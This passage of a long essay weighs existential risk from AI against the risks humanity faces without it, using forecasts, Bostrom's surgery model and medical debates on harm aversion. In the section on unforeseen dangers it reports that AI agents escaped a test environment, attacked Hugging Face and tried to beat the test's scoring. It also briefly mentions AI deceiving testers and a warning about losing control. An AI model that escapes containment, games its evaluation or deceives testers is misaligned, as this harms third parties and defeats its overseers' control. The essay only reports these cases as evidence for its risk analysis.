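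Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the EA Forum, thinks Ord's figures are many orders of magnitude too high. His estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war comes to about 6 in 10 billion per century, less than a millionth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. His estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and terrorist attacks are even lower.

Grilo then argues that even extinction needn't be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species might evolve. He assumes this would take 132 million years on average, which is twice the time since the last mass extinction, to allow for further impacts that interrupt evolution. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no such species appears is e^−7.6, or about 0.05%. On these assumptions, a repeat of the impact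 that killed the dinosaurs would be an existential catastrophe in only about 1 in 2,000 cases.

This argument takes Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" quite literally, and it has only weak grounds for inferring an average waiting time from one example of evolution. Intelligence took 66 million years to appear after that impact, but we could not have observed a planet where it failed to appear. The argument also doesn't apply to lasting dictatorships or collapses, in which people survive and no other species has the chance to replace them. The dangers Grilo lists account for very little of Ord's total. Even if Grilo is right about nuclear war and asteroids, the baseline would still be several percent unless engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies are also far less dangerous than Ord thinks.

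The blogger Scott Alexander is at the other extreme. He thinks that without AI, there is at least a 50% chance that within a hundred years humanity will be either dead, most probably through synthetic biology, or in severe decline. The causes of decline he lists include economic stagnation, growing authoritarianism and falling birth rates. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

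His 50% may include declines from which humanity could recover, so it would be wrong to use it as b next to a p of 20%. He doesn't say how much of the 50% those declines make up. If they made up four-fifths of it, his baseline would be 10%, and AI would be the greater danger on his own numbers.

No survey seems to have asked for the total risk if advanced AI is never built. The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with two-thirds of that risk coming from AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. The institute gives no total for the slow scenario, but if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%.

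These numbers imply a rough residual risk. With rapid progress, other causes account for 5 of the 90 percentage points in which AI causes no catastrophe, so e is about 5.6%. With slow progress, it is about 4.8%. The panel as a whole therefore doesn't seem to expect powerful AI to protect humanity from anything on this scale, whereas in the illustration AI cuts the other dangers from 8% to 1%.

The calculation is fragile because it treats medians from different questions as if they came from one person. A world with slow progress also has plenty of AI and may well get more after 2030. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, so they may have attributed to AI a war or pandemic that others would count separately. But if experts widely believed that AI would remove most other dangers, the total for the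 rapid scenario should show some sign of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next round was about AI's benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction, but it reports no question about catastrophes averted.

### How much of the danger AI could remove

The surveys don't supply e, so the researcher has to build it up from the separate hazards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the general case that safe and powerful AI could, in principle, automate many kinds of measures against other catastrophes. How much this would help depends on the hazard.

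Asteroids are the easiest natural threat to protect against. They have to be found early and pushed off course, and NASA showed in 2022, without advanced AI, that a spacecraft can shift a small asteroid's orbit by hitting it. Software that picks out faint objects in telescope images would help, and it hardly requires solving alignment because it pursues no goals of its own. Supervolcanoes are harder because nobody knows how to stop one, so AI would have to help people grow food under a darkened sky. AI also does little to make natural events more likely. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural events at 1 in 10,000, so even perfect protection would lower the baseline by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

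AI has more scope to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and much more scope to increase it. AI could help check whether a missile warning is real, verify arms treaties, or feed survivors after a war, and systems well short of human level might do each of these. To make nuclear war impossible, though, an AI would need either the trust of every nuclear power or the ability to overrule them, and in the second case the outcome would depend on its goals. AI can also make the danger worse. For example, better submarine tracking might convince a government that it could lose its deterrent in a first strike. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people already hand over decisions about whom to kill in war. Whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk overall is uncertain.

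Engineered pandemics matter more, because Ord gives them about thirty times the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. To protect against them, people have to screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, notice unusual infections early, and design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine or drug to billions of people. Specialised AI could speed up the screening, detection and design without general intelligence. It can do less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing, at least until it also runs them.

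The institute's panel offers some indirect evidence about that chain. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. But many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would make the difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems, more than a lack of drugs, keep these diseases going. The same health systems would have much less time to respond to a new pandemic, and someone might have designed the virus to defeat the available treatments.

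On the attacker's side, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in summer 2025 and published it in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

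The trial is evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It doesn't rule out that they doubled a beginner's chance of success. It also didn't test 2026 models or trained biologists, who have more to gain from advice about the hard steps. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI systems have already helped scientists design new viruses.

Nobody appears to have run the matching experiment for defence. One could give some teams AI and others only the internet, hand each a sample from a simulated outbreak, and measure how long they take to identify the pathogen and propose a countermeasure. Until someone does this, an estimator who counts AI's harm as zero because no effect has been measured should also count its benefit as zero.

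Protecting against unforeseen dangers, the last large item in Ord's table, would require the greatest ability from AI. It would have to recognise a dangerous discovery before anyone exploits it, then develop a defence or prevent people from using the discovery. A system with enough authority to do that would need to be aligned, and recent experience isn't encouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, mainly to work out how the test was scored and to beat it, according to SMARTmania. AI would also make unforeseen dangers arrive sooner, because a system that can develop defences can usually discover new weapons too.

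LeCun is more optimistic about this contest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. In this reconstruction, he argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. His historical claim concerns weapons that left enough survivors to develop a countermeasure. The paper also gives Yampolskiy's reply that existential risks allow no second chance.

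On Ord's numbers, if AI completely removed the danger from natural events, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, the baseline would fall only from about 8.7% to 8.4%. If AI also ended engineered pandemics, the baseline would still be about 5.3%. To reach the 1% in the illustration, AI would also have to deal with most of the dangers that Ord files under "unforeseen" and "other". The tools people can already picture, such as vaccine design and DNA screening, therefore don't justify a residual risk of 1%. Only a much more capable system could reduce the risk that far, and it would have to be aligned and in a position to act. With weaker AI, or aligned AI that governments don't allow to act, e should be closer to 5% than to 1%. With e at 5%, AI lowers the total danger only if p is below about 3.2%, as calculated earlier.

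### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates like these. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to rely on past cases, as an insurer does, but no past case resembles the loss of control over a superintelligence. The second is to combine past cases with theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI at least a 12% chance of causing extinction, while a quarter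 of the superforecasters gave it a chance close to zero.

They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether somebody exaggerates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Their forecasts differ on so few questions, and by so little, that telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

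The argument is sound for estimates around 1%, but it weakens quickly as they get larger. By the essay's formula, if a forecaster never went below 10%, her scores would reveal this after roughly ten thousand forecasts under the first rule. On track records alone, the argument therefore casts more doubt on the superforecasters' 0.38% than on a 10% estimate. The lack of comparable past cases is a more serious objection, and it applies to both estimates.

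Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published numbers to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the upper end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor admit there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

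Other evidence also suggests that the numbers are unstable. In a survey of the general public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the format of the question. AI researchers also gave inconsistent answers in the latest AI Impacts survey. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but didn't give the same chance to all occupations becoming automatable until 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

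Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody knows the risk, but also that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asked, how do they know whether restrictions would raise or lower it? And shouldn't the policies also work if the risk turns out to be high?

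The reply succeeds against the claim about restrictions, which needs a comparison of the kind they call impossible. It doesn't answer the point about the burden of proof, which is about what a government may impose on people who disagree with it. But the burden also falls on anyone who wants to speed up AI because they think the world is too dangerous without it. Doing so would expose everyone to AI's risks on the basis of an estimate of b. Except for asteroids and other natural events, that estimate has no better foundation. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies make up most of Ord's baseline, and neither has a long record of past cases or a theory to base an estimate on.

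*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes a more practical approach to the same difficulty, using the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the best available. It warns that they may be wrong and that the experts and superforecasters disagree substantially. It is hard to see an alternative for somebody who has to decide anyway, because a government that refuses to use any number still acts as if the risk were high or low.

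Another reader of the essay raised a difficulty that better data wouldn't remove. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if people do nothing and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity and because companies already work on making their systems do what users want as part of making a good product. Although there is no single natural level of safety effort to assume, an estimator can state a level and estimate p for it, as the 272 experts did when they assumed practical countermeasures. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here therefore goes too far. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than an overall probability.

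Whether more evidence would narrow the range depends on what people disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, which brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of such discussion produced little convergence. They used language models to compare arguments from the same podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagree about present facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but they differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a first failure. Evidence can accumulate on both questions, and the second also affects the baseline, since a society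 that can't recover from its first mistake with AI may not recover from one with an engineered virus.

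## The case for a single net figure

The researcher may have to advise somebody who can't wait for better estimates, however shaky hers are. Suppose a world government must either build advanced AI now or never build it. The case for giving it a single net figure assumes that people should judge a choice by the difference it makes to what happens. It also assumes that a world without AI is dangerous too, so building AI raises total risk by less than the danger AI brings. The government should therefore compare total risk in the two worlds, 10.9% with AI and 8% without it, and choose the lower. On this view, the 10% risk from AI matters only because it makes up most of the 10.9%.

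A government that cares only about whether a catastrophe happens should refuse to build AI at both of the extremes found earlier. At the first, AI causes a catastrophe in 10.9% of cases and averts one in 8%. At the second, it causes one in 2.9% and averts none. Let L be the loss from one catastrophe. Building AI changes the expected loss by the caused risk times L minus the averted risk times L. This is 0.109L − 0.08L at the first extreme and 0.029L − 0 at the second, so the expected loss rises by 0.029L at both. The government would therefore gain nothing from learning which extreme is true.

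This reasoning assumes that all catastrophes are equally bad and that surviving is worth the same with AI as without it. If life with AI would be better, the government should multiply the value of each future by the chance of reaching it and compare the results. In the illustration, that chance is 89.1% with AI and 92% without, so building AI is the better choice if the future with it is at least 3.3% more valuable. The net figure alone doesn't give this threshold. If the total risks were 52.9% with AI and 50% without, the gap would still be 2.9 points, but the future with AI would have to be 6.2% more valuable. The argument therefore supports reporting the two totals even more strongly than reporting the difference between them.

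### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a version of the argument that depends almost entirely on the value of surviving. He is answering people who want to ban superintelligence, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

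Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because humanity has no risk-free alternative, whereas someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, she can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that slowly rises. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health.

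His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People whose risk stayed at that level would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

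(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on what superintelligence can do for medicine. If it added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, a case Bostrom also considers, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The threshold also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Later in the paper, Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year. At that rate, a person with a constant yearly death rate m has 1/(m + 0.03) discounted years ahead of her, which is about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it. The threshold for the same choice between building superintelligence and never building it then falls to about 44%.

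Extra years may also matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. He adjusts for this with a standard formula and a typical value from health economics. This adjustment alone would lower the threshold only to about 93%.

### Deaths and existential catastrophes

Bostrom nets the two effects and also changes the unit. He counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive, which are not existential catastrophes. If everyone alive today died of old age and their descendants flourished for a million years, his model would count only the deaths.

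Changing the unit can reverse the advice. If AI-caused risk is 10%, an illustrative figure, launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 1,260, but it would also raise the total risk of existential catastrophe from 8% to 10.9%. If the government counts existential catastrophes and values survival equally in both worlds, building is the safer option only when AI-caused risk is below about 7.1%. If it counts years of life for people now alive, the threshold is 97%. Both calculations compare a world with AI to a world without it, so netting can't explain the difference between the two thresholds.

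Bostrom calls his approach "person-affecting", meaning that it considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for future work an impersonal analysis, which would also include everyone who might live later, and says that existential risk becomes a central concern there. In a footnote, he recalls his 2003 finding that very long delays can in theory be best from the impersonal point of view if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

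The surgery comparison therefore fits individuals much better than it fits humanity. The heart patient will die within months if she does nothing, whereas in the illustration, humanity without AI has a 92% chance of getting through the century without an existential catastrophe. Its condition is serious but far from terminal.

Even an average over people now alive combines conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. This hardly matters in the build-or-never model, where a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 99.3% and a person with 70 years left up to 95%. It matters more when people can also choose to wait, which Bostrom models in the rest of the paper.

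### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects above all to the exclusion of future generations, which surprises him because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He calls the passage that announces the restriction a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer critics who find the recommendations reckless by saying that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might destroy everything before the impersonal analysis appears.

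That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to base policy on the 97%, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong given its assumptions. Häggström's objection about preferences is stronger, because it applies even if only living people count. Bostrom measures how long and how well they live, but most people want other things too. Häggström, for example, cares about future generations. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, but only for others who are alive today, and he concludes that it mostly cancels out. Häggström also expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. He offers no survey, but it is hard to believe that many people would answer 95%.

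One could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström regards that reply as paternalism, which he won't accept when there is a 95% chance that everyone dies. He wants informed consent instead. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and the surgery comparison makes the omission more conspicuous, because a surgeon who calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs her consent.

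Häggström's objections to Bostrom are compatible with netting. He agrees that one should consider both the pros and the cons of any action, but disagrees with Bostrom about whose interests and which preferences to include, and about who is entitled to decide. A government could meet all his demands and still compare the world with AI to the world without it.

### The same dispute in medicine

Some statisticians object to netting. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die whether they receive a drug or a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Its average effect is zero in both cases. But if the drug also relieves pain, everyone would be happy to take it in the first case, while only people in unbearable pain would take it in the second.

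Their main example is a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover, among both men and women, so the average benefit is 28 points. The trial alone shows only that between 0% and 21% of all patients would be killed by the drug but recover without it. These are Fréchet bounds, like the earlier limits on caused risk.

Mueller and Pearl narrow the range by adding a survey of patients who choose for themselves. Of the men, 70% take the drug, and 70% of those recover, which is 49% of all men. The recovery rate is also 49% when the trial gives the drug to everyone, so the men who would have avoided it must never recover when they receive it. Without the drug, 70% of the avoiders recover. These men are 21% of all men, and the drug would kill them. For the average benefit to be 28 points, it must save another 49%. The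 same reasoning, applied to the women's different survey results, shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a serious risk to consider.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". A doctor who can't tell which men the drug would kill should treat them all, because 49% will then recover instead of 21%. If he puts avoiding harm first and treats only when the chance of benefit is at least three times the chance of harm, he will refuse to treat men, whose chances are 49% and 21%, and 28 more in every hundred will die. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how anyone could regard that as ethical.

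Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, because they argue that such facts may not exist unless the world is completely deterministic. The survey method also works only if the people in the trial and the people in the survey are alike, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible.

A doctor could treat whenever the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm is greater than λ times the probability of harm, where λ measures how averse he is to causing harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case in which λ is zero. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) say that they promote neither approach, but they note that if harm is given extra weight when the outcome is death, more people will, in general, die.

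*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows how strange the results can be. A man has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6, but he may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. He should switch. If the two guns are independent, then in 42 equally likely cases he survives with either gun in 30 and dies with either in 1. Switching saves him in 6 cases and kills him in 5. If he gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved, the 5 deaths outweigh the 6 lives, and he keeps the more dangerous gun.

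They then describe a case with the same probabilities where the extra weight is less absurd. One snakebite antidote fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. Switching to the second antidote lowers the death rate, but it kills particular people whom the first would have saved. There are no such people in the roulette case, because the spin of the cylinder decides who dies.

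Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend harm aversion against the charge of incoherence in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that harm-averse preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that a person has preferences over what would have happened as well as what does happen. They reuse the roulette numbers for a judge who must release a defendant or set bail. Bail lowers the rate of rearrest from 1/6 to 1/7. But if the outcomes under bail and release are independent, 12% of all defendants would be rearrested under bail but not if released. A judge can rationally give extra weight to the harm that the state does to these people.

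Koch and colleagues also identify the kinds of harm aversion that a person could apply knowing only the probabilities of each outcome under each option. With just two options, those kinds always give the same advice as some rule that ignores what would have happened otherwise. So in a choice between building AI and never building it, any harm aversion whose advice differs from that of every such rule requires more information than the two totals provide. With three or more options, such as building now, building later and never building, the equivalence no longer holds.

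### What each side would advise about AI

Dawid and Senn's reasoning implies that the government should compare 10.9% with 8% and ignore how many catastrophes AI causes and how many it averts. A harm-averse government that followed Mueller and Pearl would also want to know how many AI causes and averts. In the illustration, both governments refuse to build, because building raises the total and giving extra weight to harm strengthens the case against building.

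They can disagree if building AI lowers the total. If AI-caused risk is 5% instead of 10%, total risk with AI is 5.95%, or 2.05 percentage points below the baseline. The table shows the effect of the government counting each AI-caused catastrophe twice, depending on how likely it is that a catastrophe would happen whether or not AI is built.

| Catastrophes that happen either way | Caused risk | Averted risk | Averted minus caused | Averted minus twice caused |
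|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95% | 8.00% | +2.05 points | −3.90 points |
| As many as chance would produce | 5.47% | 7.52% | +2.05 points | −3.42 points |
| As many as possible | 0% | 2.05% | +2.05 points | +2.05 points |

A government that looks only at outcomes builds in all three cases. A government that counts caused catastrophes twice builds only in the last, and it can't tell from the two totals which case it is in. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) gives a cautious way to decide anyway, which is to divide the average benefit by the greatest possible harm. Here that is 2.05/5.95, or about 0.34. The government can therefore build, whatever the overlap, if it counts a caused catastrophe as at most 1.34 times as important as an averted one.

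Harm aversion also makes the answer depend on which option counts as the intervention. In the earlier independent case with an AI-caused risk of 10%, AI averts a risk of 7.1%. A government that gives double weight to harms caused by intervening would reject a proposal to build AI. If companies were about to build AI and the proposal were to ban it, the government would reject that too, because the ban would prevent the 10% risk but cause the 7.1% risk, which would count as 14.2%. Avoiding this inconsistency requires a moral reason to treat one option as the default, such as a belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

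The medical case for harm aversion is also weaker when applied to humanity as a whole. The drug saves some men by killing others, and one can reasonably ask whether a doctor may do that. In the illustration, only one of the thousand histories will happen, and the same people face both the danger from AI and the danger from everything else, so the choice doesn't kill one population to save another. Some unfairness remains between old and young, and between people alive now and those who come later, but counting caused and averted catastrophes doesn't measure it. For a choice between only these two options, Dawid and Senn have the better argument.

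But Mueller and Pearl are right that an average can hide a better option. If doctors could identify the men the drug would kill, they could leave those men untreated, and 70% of all men would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn accept this, and would use a man's own wish to take or avoid the drug as ordinary information about him. With the invented numbers, that wish separates the two groups perfectly. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue more generally that the two ways of analysing harm always agree about whether it is present, and that supporters of either will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

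The counterpart for AI would be a sign, visible in advance, that building is especially dangerous. Suppose most AI catastrophes happen in possible futures where governments have failed to agree on inspections. The government could then choose to build only after such an agreement, and compare the total risk of this third option with the totals for building and never building. But it would find the third option only by asking how AI causes catastrophes, and the net figures for the other two don't include that information.

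### Counting only one side

People who argue about AI often count only the harms of building it or only the benefits, and a net figure makes that harder. Bostrom describes opponents who ask whether it wouldn't be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. In the illustration they would be right to refuse, because total risk is 8% without AI and 10.9% with it. But if the baseline were 20%, and AI still cut the other dangers to 1%, refusing would leave total risk at 20% instead of 10.9%. The risk from AI itself is 10% in both cases, so someone who looked only at that figure would miss the difference.

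Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat the 170,000 people who die every day, or the fall in other dangers from 8% to 1%, as sufficient reason to build AI. If AI itself has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, building it raises the total risk from 8% to about 11%. Stating the total risk with and without AI requires estimating both the danger from AI and the dangers from other causes.

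## The case for separate estimates

Hardly anyone has directly discussed whether a researcher who has estimated both dangers should publish only the difference between them. No published work seems to argue in full for estimating AI-caused risk and baseline risk separately and combining them only to make a decision. McAleese roughly follows this procedure without defending it. He surveys estimates of the danger from superintelligence, separately considers how its arrival would change natural and man-made dangers, and only then asks whether it should arrive early or late.

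Other writers want to split up the danger from AI itself. *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls the term "actively harmful", partly because it has many meanings and people may disagree about each for different reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by the chance that it becomes permanent, then adds the probability of existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The 10% in the illustration could, for example, be a 16% chance of catastrophe with a 50% chance that it becomes permanent, plus a 2% chance of gradual loss of control. The split is meant to let people investigate each claim separately. That is also a reason to separate AI-caused risk from baseline risk, though the paper doesn't do so.

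### Different evidence, different errors

Estimates of AI-caused risk depend on how AI systems behave in tests, theories about what goals they will acquire, and guesses about how careful their makers will be. Estimates of baseline risk depend on the record of nuclear near-misses, the cost of making a virus, and guesses about future inventions. Few people are expert in both areas. A leak from a virology laboratory is evidence about the 8% baseline risk, while an AI system that deceives its testers is evidence about the 10% AI-caused risk.

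Publishing the components lets a reader correct the one he knows about. If a biologist thinks the baseline is 12%, he can compare that with the researcher's 10.9% estimate of total risk with AI and conclude that building AI lowers total risk by 1.1 points. If the researcher has published only "+2.9 points", he can't make the correction, because he doesn't know what baseline she assumed.

Separate figures are also easier to follow over time. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that much of the value of forecasts comes from watching them change. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. A series of net figures for AI would be much harder to interpret than this rise. If engineered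 viruses became easier to make and the baseline rose from 8% to 11%, with nothing else changed, the net figure would fall from +2.9 points to −0.1, so it would look better because the world had become more dangerous.

There is a good reply to all this, which is that the two estimates may go wrong together. Suppose that both dangers depend mainly on how competent governments are, and nobody knows how competent they will be:

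| | AI-caused risk | Total risk with AI | Baseline risk | Net figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent governments | 5% | 5.95% | 3% | +2.95 points |
| Incompetent governments | 15% | 15.85% | 13% | +2.85 points |

The residual risk is 1% in both rows. If the rows are equally likely, the averages are again 10% and 8%. Each danger might be ten points higher or lower depending on the governments, yet the net figure hardly changes. The researcher could therefore be confident about the difference between the two dangers while being very unsure about each one. Statisticians use the same effect when they test two treatments on the same patients, so that differences between patients cancel out.

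A forecaster has to estimate both the danger from AI and the baseline danger, under competent and incompetent governments, to find out whether the errors cancel. If incompetence added ten points to the danger from AI and only two to the baseline, it would still add eight points to the net figure, so most of the uncertainty would remain. Shared errors are therefore a good reason to calculate the difference, but not to discard the two estimates.

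### Protection depends on safety

AI can protect people from other dangers only if it meets the condition in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* of being "safe and robust". A system can fail to meet that condition without killing anyone. Its owners may not trust it enough to use it, in which case it won't help to stop a pandemic.

If this happens in a third of the histories in which AI causes no catastrophe, and the risk from other sources stays at 8% in that third, the residual risk averages 3.3% instead of 1%. The total risk with AI is then 13%.

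Better alignment would lower both AI-caused risk and residual risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has now joined its board, as expecting that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. People could hardly rely on such a system for protection. Suppose instead that safety research halves both AI-caused risk, to 5%, and the share of systems that nobody dares to use, from a third to a sixth. The residual risk falls to about 2.2%, and total risk with AI is 7.1%, below the baseline. An analyst who updated only the AI-caused risk and left the residual risk at 3.3% would get a total of 8.2% and advise against building.

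The benefit of AI shrinks as its danger grows, which is a reason not to subtract a fixed benefit from a fixed danger. This link is also the best argument against having separate groups make the two estimates without talking to each other. If AI researchers estimate one figure and pandemic specialists the other, they may assume different levels of alignment, and their estimates will then apply to different scenarios. The two groups need to agree on a scenario before estimating both risks for it.

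### What a small net figure can hide

If AI-caused risk is 40%, residual risk is 2% and baseline risk is 41.2%, total risk with AI is also 41.2%, so the net figure is zero. The net figure would still be zero if all the risks were about a hundred times smaller. In the first case, humanity has a two-in-five chance of catastrophe whether or not it builds AI, and should be searching hard for some other option. In the second, people could reasonably decide whether to build AI based on what it would do for medicine or jobs.

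One could redefine P(doom) as the change in existential risk due to AI, which could be negative. Someone who expects a 90% risk without AI and a 5% risk with it would then have a P(doom) of −85%. This would help because people who hear a P(doom) often assume that the risk without AI is zero. But both of the worlds above would have a P(doom) of zero.

Leaving out the baseline, meaning the risk humanity would face without AI, can also make a sensible view look foolish. AI as Normal Technology notes that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Her description would be coherent if she thought the baseline was 30%, but much stranger if she thought it was 1%.

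Reporting the two totals instead of the difference would answer the example of the two worlds, but it wouldn't show how much of the risk AI causes. Total risk with AI is 10.9% if AI-caused risk is 10% and residual risk is 1%, and also if AI-caused risk is 3% and residual risk is about 8.1%. With a baseline of 8%, the government should refuse to build in both cases, but for different reasons. In the first case, building becomes the safer choice once AI-caused risk falls below 7.1%. In the second, the residual risk alone exceeds the baseline, so no amount of alignment work would be enough unless it also made AI more useful as a defence.

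*Taboo p(doom)* makes a similar point about outcomes. Two people can have the same P(doom) even if one expects AI to kill everyone and the other expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and people may live very well. Preventing these outcomes probably requires different measures, so the total alone would also be a poor guide to where money should go.

### Room for fudging

People who want a particular answer can often get it by adjusting whichever number is hardest to check. With the illustrative numbers, an enthusiast can make AI appear protective by adding only three points to the baseline and attributing them to "unforeseen dangers", which nobody can disprove. An opponent can leave the baseline alone and claim that AI would protect against nothing, which raises the residual risk from 1% to 8% and the net figure from +2.9 points to +9.2. Both can do this without changing the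 10% estimate of the risk from AI, which is the subject of most of the public argument.

A claim about net risk is even harder to dispute when it includes no numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, but they don't estimate how much danger restrictions would remove or how much they would add. Hickman writes that their claim invites the question "by how much?" Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks, and she asks what range.

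People can still make up their numbers when the estimates are separate. Separating them may even help partisans, who can quote the figure that suits them and ignore the other. With a net figure, they at least have to admit that there are two sides.

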